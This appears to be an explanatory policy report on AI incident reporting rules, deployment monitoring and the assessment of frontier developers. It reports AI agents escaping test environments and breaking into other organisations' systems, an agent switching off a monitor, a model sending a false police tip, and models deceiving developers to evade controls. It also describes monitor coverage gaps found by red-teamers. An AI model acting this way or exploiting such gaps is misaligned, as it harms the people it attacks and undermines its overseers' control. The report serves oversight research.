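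Definitions have been changing quickly. At a NIST workshop in May 2026, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed two categories: attacks on AI systems, and harm caused by an AI system's development, use or malfunction. The second category included a criminal using a model to help build a bioweapon, which the October definition of a control incident leaves out. Unlike the October definition, it required harm. Incident counts under the two definitions therefore can't be compared.

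In its press release, the NSA (2026) describes control incidents more narrowly than the full guidance does, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A company that read only the press release might not report an agent that switched off a monitor inside the laboratory, which the full guidance would cover.

### Who must report what

| Rule | Events to report | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Do training and testing count? |
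|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | "Critical safety incidents", most of which involve death, injury or catastrophic harm | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | Yes, but only if the event is grave enough |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Essentially the same | Developers covered by the act, to the state, where an agency called DIGIT monitors incidents | 72 hours | As in California |
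| EU AI Act, Article 55, in force | "Serious incidents" | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Unclear |
| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance, October 2026 | Control incidents and near misses | Organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, to the three agencies | Voluntary | Yes, explicitly |

Illinois will also have a 72-hour deadline from the beginning of 2027, again with essentially California's definition.

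Under that definition, a critical safety incident occurs when someone steals or tampers with a model's parameters, causing death or injury; when a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm; when a developer loses control of a model, which then kills or injures someone; or when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The last kind requires no injury, but it excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it.

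Most of these criteria depend on the damage done rather than on what the system did. A model that escapes its test environment and does little harm outside may reveal as much about the developer's controls as one that hurts someone, but only the second clearly has to be reported. Fischer and Presta conclude that none of the breakouts so far has clearly met the American states' reporting threshold. The EU's definition has a similar gap. It covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property. The European Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count too, but its guidance is not binding.

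Reporting deadlines are also less effective than they appear. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. If the false police tip had been reportable, the nine weeks in which Anthropic didn't know about it would not have counted. A developer can therefore meet every deadline despite poor monitoring, and may never face one if it doesn't monitor at all. A shorter period, like New York's 72 hours, doesn't change this, but a duty to look for incidents would.

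No federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts, according to Fischer and Presta. But a new White House task force said in October 2026 that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it has put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the process. The voluntary guidance could gain legal force through SB 53, which lets California designate a federal guidance document as a substitute for its own reporting rules if the document's standards are at least as strict. If California did so, a developer that chose to follow the guidance instead of the state rules would break state law if it then failed to comply.

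All three laws apply mainly to the largest models. Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models, running on local machines, could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. A developer can't see what people do with a model they have downloaded, so it has little to report. Matias and Zhang want reporting duties to extend along the supply chain to those who deploy AI, and want regulators to consider how autonomous a system is and which tools it can use, as well as the model's size.

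### What the AI Incident Database shows

Researchers studying how AI incidents come to light rely mostly on public collections. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which records AI failures and harms from published accounts. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) uses it to examine whether, when a system fails, there is any evidence of the monitoring and reporting that regulators expect.

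They started with 1,365 records, kept those from 2020 to 2026 that were relevant to oversight after release, and removed scams, deliberate misuse, misinformation and copyright disputes. That left 480 incidents. A program then searched the text of the reports and the database's own fields for signs that the organisation had followed nine provisions from the EU's AI Act, the EU's data protection law and NIST's voluntary risk framework. It counted words such as "recall" or "shutdown" as evidence that someone had withdrawn a system. For each provision that applied, it classed the incident as compliant, partly compliant, non-compliant or lacking sufficient evidence.

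In 77.1% of the incidents, Mumtaz and colleagues found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 of the AI Act requires for high-risk systems after release. They found no evidence of a report for 82.9% of the incidents serious enough to require one under Article 73. The organisation recalled, suspended or removed the system in 57.5% of cases, usually after harm had occurred and under outside pressure.

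The 77.1% includes incidents where the public record didn't mention monitoring, so it is not the share of organisations that failed to monitor their systems. A journalist writing about a faulty hiring tool will describe the people it rejected, but has little reason to mention the company's monitoring software. If the article leaves it out, the program finds no keywords. Mumtaz and colleagues usually recorded such incidents as non-compliant. Under the data protection law, however, they mostly recorded "insufficient evidence" when the public record didn't mention safeguards, and this classification accounts for 92.2% of the incidents that law covers. The researchers have not yet compared the program's classifications with those of legal experts.

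"Non-compliant" also doesn't mean that anyone broke the law. The EU adopted the AI Act only in June 2024, more than four years after the sample begins, and the database covers incidents worldwide. The study is better read as evidence that outsiders can learn very little about monitoring from public reports.

Its most striking result is that compliance differed sharply by who found the incident. Organisations detected 24 of the 480 incidents through their own monitoring, and Mumtaz and colleagues classed 87.5% of these as at least partly compliant with Article 72. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or courts revealed the other 456, and the paper classed 5.3% of those as at least partly compliant. A statistical test showed that a difference this large would almost never arise by chance.

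A bigger worry than chance is that the comparison is partly circular. The program judged compliance with Article 72 using monitoring keywords and the database's record of how the incident was detected, so organisations that found their own incidents scored well on monitoring partly for that reason. The comparison then groups incidents by whether the organisation found them itself. Some of the gap between 87.5% and 5.3% is therefore built into the method, and the published figures don't show how much. The corresponding gap under NIST's framework, which includes responses such as withdrawing a system, is much smaller, at 95.8% against 58.1%.

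The number of cases is also small, which the percentages don't show. Compliant organisations account for 21 incidents in the first group and about 24 in the second, so roughly half the organisations with visible monitoring learned of the incident from someone else.

Mumtaz and colleagues also acknowledge that organisations that monitor their systems may be better run in general, and that the database probably misses incidents that companies find and fix quietly. These missing incidents could also distort the finding that outsiders detected 95% of incidents. Suppose companies caught 500 of 1,000 incidents and outsiders caught the rest. If all the incidents outsiders caught became public, but only 25 of those companies caught did, outsiders would have detected 95% of the 525 incidents in the database, but only half of all incidents.

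### GovAI's seven recommendations

The summer's breakouts became public through independent research and through disclosures by AI companies, government testers and the companies that the agents had breached. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that Zaheed Kara wrote for the research organisation in September 2026, takes this as a sign that mandatory reporting isn't working, since several jurisdictions already had it. The brief makes seven recommendations:

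1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable attribution of agents, so that people can tell whose agent did something.
5. Specify which data frontier developers must preserve.
6. Encourage candid, early reports by piloting safe harbours, which protect those who report from some of the legal consequences.
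7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and make sure that the whole industry learns the lessons.

The second would probably make the most difference with the least effort, because the breakouts of 2026 happened largely in tests, and legislators could include them by rewriting a definition. Attribution is harder, because a company that finds an intruder in its network can't report an AI incident if it doesn't know the intruder was an AI agent, and can't warn the developer if it doesn't know whose agent it was.

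Mandatory reports of near misses could overwhelm whoever has to read them. Suppose a developer's agents carry out a million tasks a day, and a safeguard blocks a forbidden action in one of every 10,000. That developer alone would have 100 possible near misses to report each day. A regulator would need a severity scale, with full reports for only the most serious cases and totals for the rest. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that each organisation set up its own scoring, but they list a common set of severity scores as an area for future work. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also lists evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as unresolved.

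The voluntary October guidance already includes parts of GovAI's list. It covers near misses and events during training and evaluation, and Hoefer notes that it calls for preserved evidence, tamper-resistant logs and root-cause analysis. It also advises but does not require organisations to partner with independent auditors.

### Candour and accountability

GovAI's sixth recommendation is the most contentious. A good incident report sets out what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Other developers can use this information to prevent further incidents, but as Hoefer observes, a plaintiff or prosecutor can also use it to establish what the company knew and when. Companies' lawyers will therefore advise them to write less, or to write later. Matias and Zhang make a related complaint about New York's law, which they think gives some parties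 an incentive to avoid reporting.

A rough calculation shows how strong this incentive can be. Let L be what a company loses by reporting an incident, in lawsuits and bad publicity. Let p be the chance that outsiders would discover the incident anyway, and F the penalty for having concealed it. Reporting costs L. Concealment costs, on average, p × (L + F). A company that cares only about money will report if

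L < p × (L + F)

With a 10% chance of discovery, the penalty for concealment has to exceed nine times L. If a safe harbour reduces the loss from reporting to a fifth of L, and a company caught concealing an incident still loses the full L, the penalty only has to exceed L. The safe harbour makes a much smaller penalty sufficient, but some penalty is still necessary. Neither measure affects such a company if there is no chance of discovery.

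American aviation has used a limited safe harbour since the 1970s. Pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which doesn't regulate them and removes their names before it shares the lesson. If a pilot reports within ten days, the aviation regulator will generally not impose a penalty for an unintentional violation. Accidents and crimes are excluded. Such a scheme would be harder to apply to AI. So few companies work at the frontier that readers could often guess which one had filed an anonymous report, and the party asking for protection would be a large corporation instead of an individual pilot.

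One objection to safe harbours is that they can shield negligence. A developer that ran agents with careless controls could escape the consequences by reporting promptly, and the people its agents had hacked would find it harder to win compensation. Developers may also need less protection than supporters of safe harbours suppose. Fischer and Presta say that companies mostly bear no legal responsibility when their agents break out and hack someone, partly because the American computer crime law requires proof that the attacker acted intentionally. Companies with so little liability would gain little from immunity. They may stay silent more from embarrassment than from fear of liability, and no law can remove the embarrassment.

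The safe harbour could bar plaintiffs from using the report as evidence but still let them obtain the logs and question the engineers. It could also exclude recklessness, late reports and any attempt to hide facts. The case for protection is stronger for near misses than for incidents in which someone was hurt, because near misses leave no victim to compensate and outsiders are unlikely to discover them. GovAI proposes only a pilot, which seems right because nobody yet knows how AI companies would respond.

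### Reading a rising count

Suppose the number of reported incidents triples in a year. The reported number is the product of three others:

reported incidents = events × share detected × share of those reported

An overseer can't tell from the number of reports alone whether events have become more or less common. Suppose 400 events occur in the first year. Developers detect 20% of them and report half of those, which gives 40 reports. In the second year, better controls reduce the events to 300, but developers detect 60% and report 80% of those, which gives 144 reports. The number of reports has more than tripled even though AI has become safer. If detection and reporting had stayed at their first-year rates, 144 reports would have meant 1,440 events.

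Other details in the reports help an overseer interpret a change in the number of incidents. Comparing the date of each event with the date of its discovery may show that a batch of old events was discovered in the same month, which suggests that somebody started looking. If outsiders find a falling share of the incidents, the developers' own detection has probably improved. Dividing the count by the amount of work that agents did also helps, because twice as many incidents in ten times as many tasks is an improvement. Severe incidents with outside victims are harder to miss or conceal, so a rise in those is more worrying than a rise in near misses.

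The same caution applies to comparisons between companies. Anthropic's disclosures drew criticism from the police and a lot of bad press, while a developer that had not searched its logs would have had nothing to disclose. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many researchers at the AI companies think it possible that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes occurred over the summer.

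California's SB 53 keeps individual reports confidential, but from 1 January 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual anonymised summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The law defines these incidents narrowly, so the first summary could contain few or none, even though AI agents from several companies broke into other organisations' systems in the preceding year.

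## Monitoring AI systems in use

Developers can report only the incidents they know about. Their main way of finding incidents before outsiders do is deployment monitoring, which means continuously observing what AI systems do in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) presents monitoring during training and internal use as a complement to fixed tests.

Seeing a problem and stopping it are separate jobs. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish staff who correct single outputs as they appear, developers who look for patterns over weeks and redesign the system, and compliance officers who enforce laws and contracts. They warn that an organisation can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so.

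Four groups are in a position to watch, and each has different records.

| Who watches | What they log | What raises an alert | Who reviews it | What reaches an overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers watching customers | Accounts, prompts, answers, amount of use | A filter flags a request, or staff follow up a suspicious account | The developer's safety staff | Misuse reports, tips to the authorities, incidents the law requires it to report |
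| Developers watching their own agents | The agents' reasoning, commands and outputs | An AI reviewer flags an unauthorised action | More AI systems, then safety and security staff | Little, unless the developer admits outsiders or reports an incident |
| Cloud and platform companies | Customer identity, number of requests, computing power used, region | Unusual volume, or content that the platform's own filter blocks | The platform's staff | Little as a matter of routine |
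| Outsiders | Effects, such as forged documents, break-ins and payments | Somebody notices, or a count rises | Victims, journalists, researchers, regulators | Public evidence, usually without the logs behind it |

### Developers watching customers

A company that runs a model for its customers handles every request, so it can record who sent it and what the model answered. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the documentation of four large providers as of May 2026. OpenAI keeps its logs for detecting abuse for 30 days by default. Google keeps them for 90 days, or 60 days for some of its most capable models. Problems can take longer than 30 days to discover. Anthropic took more than nine weeks to notice the false police tip that one of its models sent in July 2026, and by then a 30-day log would have been deleted.

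Automatic filters check prompts and answers and block or flag whatever breaks the provider's rules. Staff decide what to do about the customer's account. Anthropic's policy, for example, allows staff to slow down, suspend or close an account.

Developers publish some of what they find this way. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two covert influence campaigns whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. Russian operators ran a fake research organisation in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there, and its local employees apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of their false claims spread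 far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published nearly 100 articles under those names between July 2025 and October 2026. The Iranian operators also generated batches of social media comments, which got few likes or replies.

The Russian accounts seem to have used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). OpenAI investigated the successes the operators described and found that campaigns that placed stories in established media appeared to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts.

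No test of the model would have revealed this, since any chatbot should help with a harmless task like writing a progress report for one's boss. The request became evidence only because OpenAI could connect it to a group of suspicious accounts.

OpenAI told the relevant authorities about both cases, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). It also rated the Russian operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level. OpenAI assigned the rating itself and chose which cases to publish. Case studies can't show how many operations went unnoticed.

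Each provider sees only part of a malicious operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described groups that appeared to use several AI models, and OpenAI's 2026 report of the same title added that such activity seldom stays on one platform. An overseer that collected findings from several providers could therefore see more than any one of them does.

### Why most alerts are false

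Suppose customers hold 10 million sessions with a model and one in 100,000 is harmful. The developer's filter detects 90% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones.

Harmful sessions: 10,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 100

True alerts: 100 × 0.9 = 90

False alarms: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Fewer than one alert in 100 is genuine, although the filter correctly clears 99.9% of harmless sessions. It also misses ten harmful sessions. If a person needs ten minutes to review an alert, reviewing all 10,090 takes about 1,680 hours. If all those sessions take place in one day, the company needs roughly 210 reviewers working eight-hour shifts.

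Developers therefore put further automatic checks between the filter and the staff. Suppose a second check passes on 90% of the true alerts and only 1% of the false alarms, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first filter's. Staff then receive 81 true alerts and 100 false ones, which four people could review in a day. However, the system now misses 19 of the 100 harmful sessions instead of 10.

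The second check is often another AI model, and how much it helps depends on how well that model judges. In Dussert's *Who judges the judges?* (2026), four small models judged 49 pairs of prompts and answers against checklists drawn from European law and other standards. They agreed with the reference answers between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time. Random guessing would give about 50% on yes-or-no questions. Changing the order of the questions lowered agreement by up to 25 percentage points. The models were small enough to run on a laptop, so these results apply more to small reviewers than to those a frontier developer would use. Dussert proposes sending a case to a person when the AI judges disagree, but has not yet tested whether disagreement identifies the cases that need human review.

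The detection rate is also uncertain, because staff would have to read about 100,000 random sessions to find a single harmful one. Companies instead test the monitor on cases where they already know the answer, which shows only how well it detects problems that somebody has thought of. An overseer should therefore ask for the number of alerts, the false-alarm rate and an explanation of how the company estimated what the monitor missed.

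### Developers watching their own agents

AI agents at a frontier developer write code and run experiments inside the company's network. The company can read everything they do without intruding on customers' privacy. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* therefore makes close monitoring a main safeguard for internal deployment.

An earlier version of OpenAI's monitor examined each agent's full history, including its chain of thought and its use of other software. It sorted the history by severity within 30 minutes of the agent finishing and passed anything unusual to the company's safety and security teams, according to Blockchain News. It flagged every case that employees had reported on their own, and some that they had not. Matching employees' reports is a modest standard, since employees may overlook the subtlest cases. A review after the agent has finished also cannot prevent the agent's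 actions, although it can lead to a repair.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a newer system that is meant to let staff step in before an incident escalates. Its stages are, in order, probes, an AI reviewer, an AI agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and a human response. An overseer without access to the model's internals couldn't run the probes, but could ask how many alerts they produced and what staff did about each one.

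METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI's monitoring had gaps in July. OpenAI has since widened its coverage, and says it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

Coverage figures depend heavily on what a company counts. OpenAI had said that its earlier monitor covered more than 99.9% of traffic. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports METR's estimate that 99.2% of the internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring, but only about 75% to 94% of another class of agent traffic. These figures don't contradict each other because they describe different traffic at different times. Coverage matters because a monitor can't catch misconduct in traffic it doesn't read. If misconduct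 is equally common in all traffic, a monitor that detects 90% of the misconduct in what it reads would detect about 68% of all misconduct at 75% coverage and about 85% at 94% coverage.

Rein and Kaufman spent three weeks on this work. They had access to OpenAI's internal code, documents and monitor settings, and interviewed about a dozen staff. Their 61-page report went to OpenAI's researchers and security staff. The public got a brief summary, so a regulator would have to ask for the details.

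Monitoring is useful only if the company will act on what it finds, even when it has to give something up. There is some evidence that OpenAI will. According to employees quoted on the blog thezvi, OpenAI observed problems with an unreleased model in internal use and withdrew it for further testing in July 2026, even though staff liked it. But the UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, so the same amount of monitoring may reveal less in future.

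### Cloud and platform companies watching workloads

Many customers use a model through a cloud company such as Amazon or Google. That company knows who each customer is, how many requests the customer makes and which region handles them. A company that only rents out chips has little information beyond its billing records.

Cloud companies can add their own checks to other companies' models. Google scans images that customers send to Anthropic's models on its platform for suspected child sexual abuse material, in addition to Anthropic's own filtering. Ansari thinks platforms are best placed to enforce rules because they can meter, filter or cut off everything that passes through them, whoever made the model.

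Overseers still have no routine access to these records, and the platform doesn't always hold the most useful ones. On Google's cloud, detailed logs of requests to other companies' models go into a database that the customer owns. An overseer investigating a customer might have to ask that customer for the evidence.

One way to create a routine channel is to follow the example of banks, which report suspicious transactions to the state. Ansari regards this as the closest precedent for monitoring AI use. He points out that authorities adjust the reporting thresholds over time instead of fixing them in law. They would have to do the same for AI, because a duty to report every alert would overwhelm them with false alarms.

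### What usage studies can tell an overseer

Developers also study ordinary use, and can do this without staff reading people's conversations. In Anthropic's Clio system, an AI model summarises conversations and groups similar ones, so analysts see patterns instead of individual chats. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study for the UK's AI Security Institute, compares several usage studies, including one based on Clio. Those studies give widely different estimates of the share of use that goes to computer and mathematical work, a field that employs 1.8% of the world's workers.

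| System | Period | Measure | Computer and mathematical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Copilot | January–September 2024 | Conversations | 6.5% |
| ChatGPT | May 2024–June 2025 | Use | 36.6% |
| Claude.ai | November 2025 | Conversations | 36.0% |
| Claude through Anthropic's developer interface | November 2025 | Use | 51.7% |
| OpenRouter, a marketplace for models | May–November 2025 | Tokens | 58.0% |
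| Comet, Perplexity's browser agent | July–October 2025 | Queries | 30.4% |

Some of the variation comes from differences in method. Microsoft's method, for instance, spreads general activities across many occupations, which lowers Copilot's figure. But the table also suggests that an overseer who studied only chatbots would underestimate how much of AI's work is programming.

Figures like these help overseers decide where to look, though a rare use may be the most dangerous one. Grouping conversations protects privacy by hiding small numbers of people, who can include criminals. If analysts see only groups of at least 1,000 conversations, they may miss the 100 harmful sessions in the example because those sessions are counted within a larger group.

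### Outsiders counting the tools that agents use

Stein's own research did not require logs from developers. Agents act through tools, which are functions that let them read a database, send an email or move money. Most large developers support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and programmers publish many of the tools online in bundles called servers.

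Stein collected 73,338 candidate servers from public repositories and used an AI model to help discard duplicates, documentation and unrelated code. That left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026. The model then sorted the tools by whether they read information, analyse it or change something ("action" tools). Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model's classification 81% of the time.

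Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months, mainly because people installed more tools that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer. An agent that misreads an instruction can do more damage with these tools than with tools that only look things up.

Public tools can give early notice of what agents will soon do. For example, someone published an unofficial tool for Google Calendar in December 2024, Anthropic added its own in April 2025, and OpenAI did so in August 2025.

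The institute also worked with the Bank of England, which wants to know whether agents could disrupt the financial system. The number of servers whose tools can make payments rose 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The number of tools of all kinds grew 36-fold over the same period, so payment tools may just have kept pace with the rest. Stein recommends using such counts to decide whom to interview and which usage data to request.

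Downloads are a rough measure of use. Stein could match only 3,854 servers to download figures, which count installations and not what agents did afterwards. Stein also counts each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. The data leave out private tools, and they can show that an agent is able to control a browser but not what it does there.

Stein expects the method to stop working if agents build their own tools as needed. Agents already help build public tools, and the share of new servers with signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

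### Ansari's ratings of 20 mechanisms

*Beyond Training* assesses which controls on inference governments could require today. Samar Ansari, who also wrote *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms on the same four-point scale. Six monitor what a system does, seven verify that the monitoring is accurate, and seven enforce limits. Ansari included a mechanism only if it had support in the academic literature and evidence from at least one provider's documentation, even if that evidence showed that no provider offers it.

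| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider already uses the underlying technology | 15, including usage accounts, output filters, rate limits and suspension of customers |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two to three years of integration | 2: sorting work by type, and proof that a computation ran in sealed hardware |
| Requires research | Key parts are missing, and may take five to ten years | 2: mathematical proofs and hardware certificates for individual outputs |
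| Speculative | Only an academic concept | 1: measuring the energy each request uses |

Fifteen of the 20 mechanisms have a commercial basis, but companies built them for purposes such as billing and preventing abuse. A regulator who suspects a company may need better usage records than the company needs for billing.

To allow for this, Ansari also rated each mechanism against 12 kinds of adversary, which combine three levels of capability with four roles: developer, deployer, user and someone who retrains the model. Thirteen of the 20 mechanisms are adequate against a user with few resources, but only three are adequate against a user with the resources of a state. Against a state-level deployer, which runs the model itself, three are partial and the other 17 are inadequate. Nearly all the mechanisms depend on a cooperative company to keep the logs and apply the filters, and a government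 with its own data centre can run the model without such a company.

The three partial ratings went to sealed hardware, cryptographic signatures on records of agents' actions, and rate limits. The rating for rate limits seems generous. Ansari argues that a deployer must still go through a commercial platform to reach commercial scale, but a government using AI for its own purposes may not need customers.

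The ratings have several weaknesses. They are based on four providers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon), and Ansari confirmed features by searching their documentation for keywords without reading it all. Amazon's user guide alone is about 4,800 pages long. A second person rated seven of the 20 mechanisms for readiness and agreed on five, but rated chain-of-thought monitoring and signed records of agents' actions one step lower. Both are among the 15, so the total would be 13 if the second rater is right. Another of the 15, reports on capability evaluations, qualifies only as a statement by the company, without independent proof.

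Nobody else checked the ratings against adversaries. The result for state-level deployers is probably still sound, because it follows from who controls the computers and depends little on fine judgements about each mechanism.

### Privacy

To monitor customers, a person or a program has to read what they write, and people ask chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. Ansari says that monitoring individual requests raises more serious privacy problems than monitoring training runs, and that the law on monitoring requests is less developed than the technology. Some customers can already limit what a provider keeps. For example, OpenAI can agree to exclude a business customer's content from its abuse logs, or not to retain the data at all.

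An overseer could ask for usage records without the text. Account details and token counts would show that a customer was using a lot of computing power, but they wouldn't have distinguished the Russian operators' progress reports from ordinary office paperwork.

As a compromise, the company could run filters on every conversation, keep only the ones they flag, and give overseers only statistics unless they have a court order for more. In the worked example, the company would keep 10,090 conversations out of 10 million. About 10,000 of those would be innocent, and staff might still read them. A lower false-alarm rate would protect privacy as well as save work.

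### Models that no provider can watch

Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the models. The developer then receives no prompts and has no account to suspend, and if the user owns the hardware, no cloud company has any records either. Ansari counts ten of the 20 mechanisms as primary tools for cloud platforms, and all ten become ineffective when users run models on their own hardware. He also thinks open-weight models are approaching the capability of the most advanced models.

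If monitoring reveals a problem in a model on a company's own servers, the company can withdraw the model or add a safeguard. A developer can't recall an open-weight model after publishing it, so the last reliable opportunity to act comes before release. The argument that overseers need tests is therefore stronger for open-weight models than for those that a company runs itself.

Outsiders can still observe an agent's effects, whichever model it uses. For example, a bank can log a suspicious payment, and a website owner can log a break-in. Stein's download counts can also include tools that people install for agents running on open-weight models. But evidence of effects often comes after the harm, and a victim may not be able to tell which model caused it. Ansari's fallback is to govern the chips that run open-weight models, which could work for the largest models but not for those that run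 on ordinary computers.

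## The developer's own conduct and what insiders say

A few managers usually decide whether to publish a model's parameters. An overseer who can't judge the model can still examine how those managers behave, as people often do with experts whose work they don't understand. For example, a patient who can't assess a surgeon's technique can find out whether the surgeon reports complications and welcomes a second opinion. Courts and bank supervisors also have long experience with managers under commercial pressure, but very little with neural networks.

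A developer's conduct also affects how far an overseer can trust the records the developer hands over. If a company has misled people about something small, its larger claims need more checking.

### What an overseer can observe

| Conduct | What to look at | How a careless company could look good |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments | The wording of a policy before and after each revision | Make promises too vague to break |
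| Disclosure | Dates of releases, incidents and the reports on them | Publish long reports that omit the worst results |
| Access for outsiders | Who got in, what they could examine and on what terms | Invite a friendly evaluator to answer a narrow question |
| Safety spending and staff | Headcount and share of computing power | Relabel ordinary product work as safety |
| Release decisions | What managers did when a warning threatened a launch date | Delay a product that wasn't ready anyway |
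| Treatment of dissent | Exit agreements, dismissals and resignations | Pay people to stay quiet |

You can often learn a lot about a company from how it interprets a vague promise. Google and OpenAI had both promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published its safety results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the usual report on a model's tests and risks. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* recounts both cases and notes that some people defended the companies because the promise set no deadline. Even if the companies kept their promise, outsiders spent weeks not knowing whether Google had tested the model for dangerous abilities.

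How a developer allocates its computing power is harder to observe. In July 2023 OpenAI publicly promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI. The team broke up within a year, and Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team never received that share. Outsiders learned about the computing power only because people with inside knowledge talked.

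A company's rules sometimes show who has the final say on a release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. The index also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a deployment without the executives' agreement.

### Costly signals

Good conduct is informative when a careless company would find it expensive to imitate. Economists call this a costly signal. The standard example comes from Michael Spence, who argued in 1973 that a degree can show employers that someone is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able people find the degree harder to get.

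Let R be what a company gains from looking careful, in customers, recruits and goodwill. An action separates careful companies from careless ones if

cost to a careful company < R < cost to a careless company

Suppose that admitting outside evaluators costs any developer $20 million in staff time and lost secrecy, and that a careless developer expects their findings to cost it another $200 million. If a reputation for care is worth $50 million, only the careful developer admits them. Both developers publish a page of safety principles, because doing so costs each of them perhaps $100,000.

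An expensive action can still reveal little about how careful a developer is. If a $1 billion gift to safety research brought in $2 billion of investment, a careless company would make the gift as readily as a careful one. So conduct becomes less informative as a reputation for safety becomes more profitable.

Few actions perfectly separate careful companies from careless ones. If 60% of careful companies and 10% of careless ones would take an action, seeing a company take it multiplies the odds that the company is careful by six. If the figures are 60% and 50%, the odds rise by only a fifth.

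### Three attempts to score companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Its staff collected public documents up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then each graded the companies in the domains they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. They gave letter grades on the American university scale, from F (0) to A+ (4.3).

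| Company | Overall | Score | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

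"Existential safety" covers a company's preparations for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and no company got better than a D+ for it.

The overall score reflects model tests as well as conduct, because one domain, current harms, includes four sets of benchmark results. Based on the published letter grades, removing that domain would keep the top four in the same order but put xAI roughly level with Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. An overseer who wants evidence independent of model tests should therefore use the governance grades instead of the overall score.

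The institute relies heavily on what companies publish. It admits that it can't verify their claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It also admits that it often can't tell a secretive company from a badly run one. Its own views affect the assessment too, since one of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call, organised by the institute, to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

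*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers' transparency out of 100, based on what they disclose about their main model and how they built it. The average fell from 58 in May 2024 to 40, partly because the index used new indicators and included companies it had not scored before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, xAI and Midjourney share nothing about their training data, their models' risks or what they do to reduce those risks.

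This index relies on company documents because it measures disclosure. Seven companies wrote their own reports for it, and the researchers compiled the other six, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Anthropic was one of the six, although the Future of Life Institute gives it the best grade of any company for sharing information. IBM's score of 95 reflects how well IBM discloses information and doesn't measure the quality of its model.

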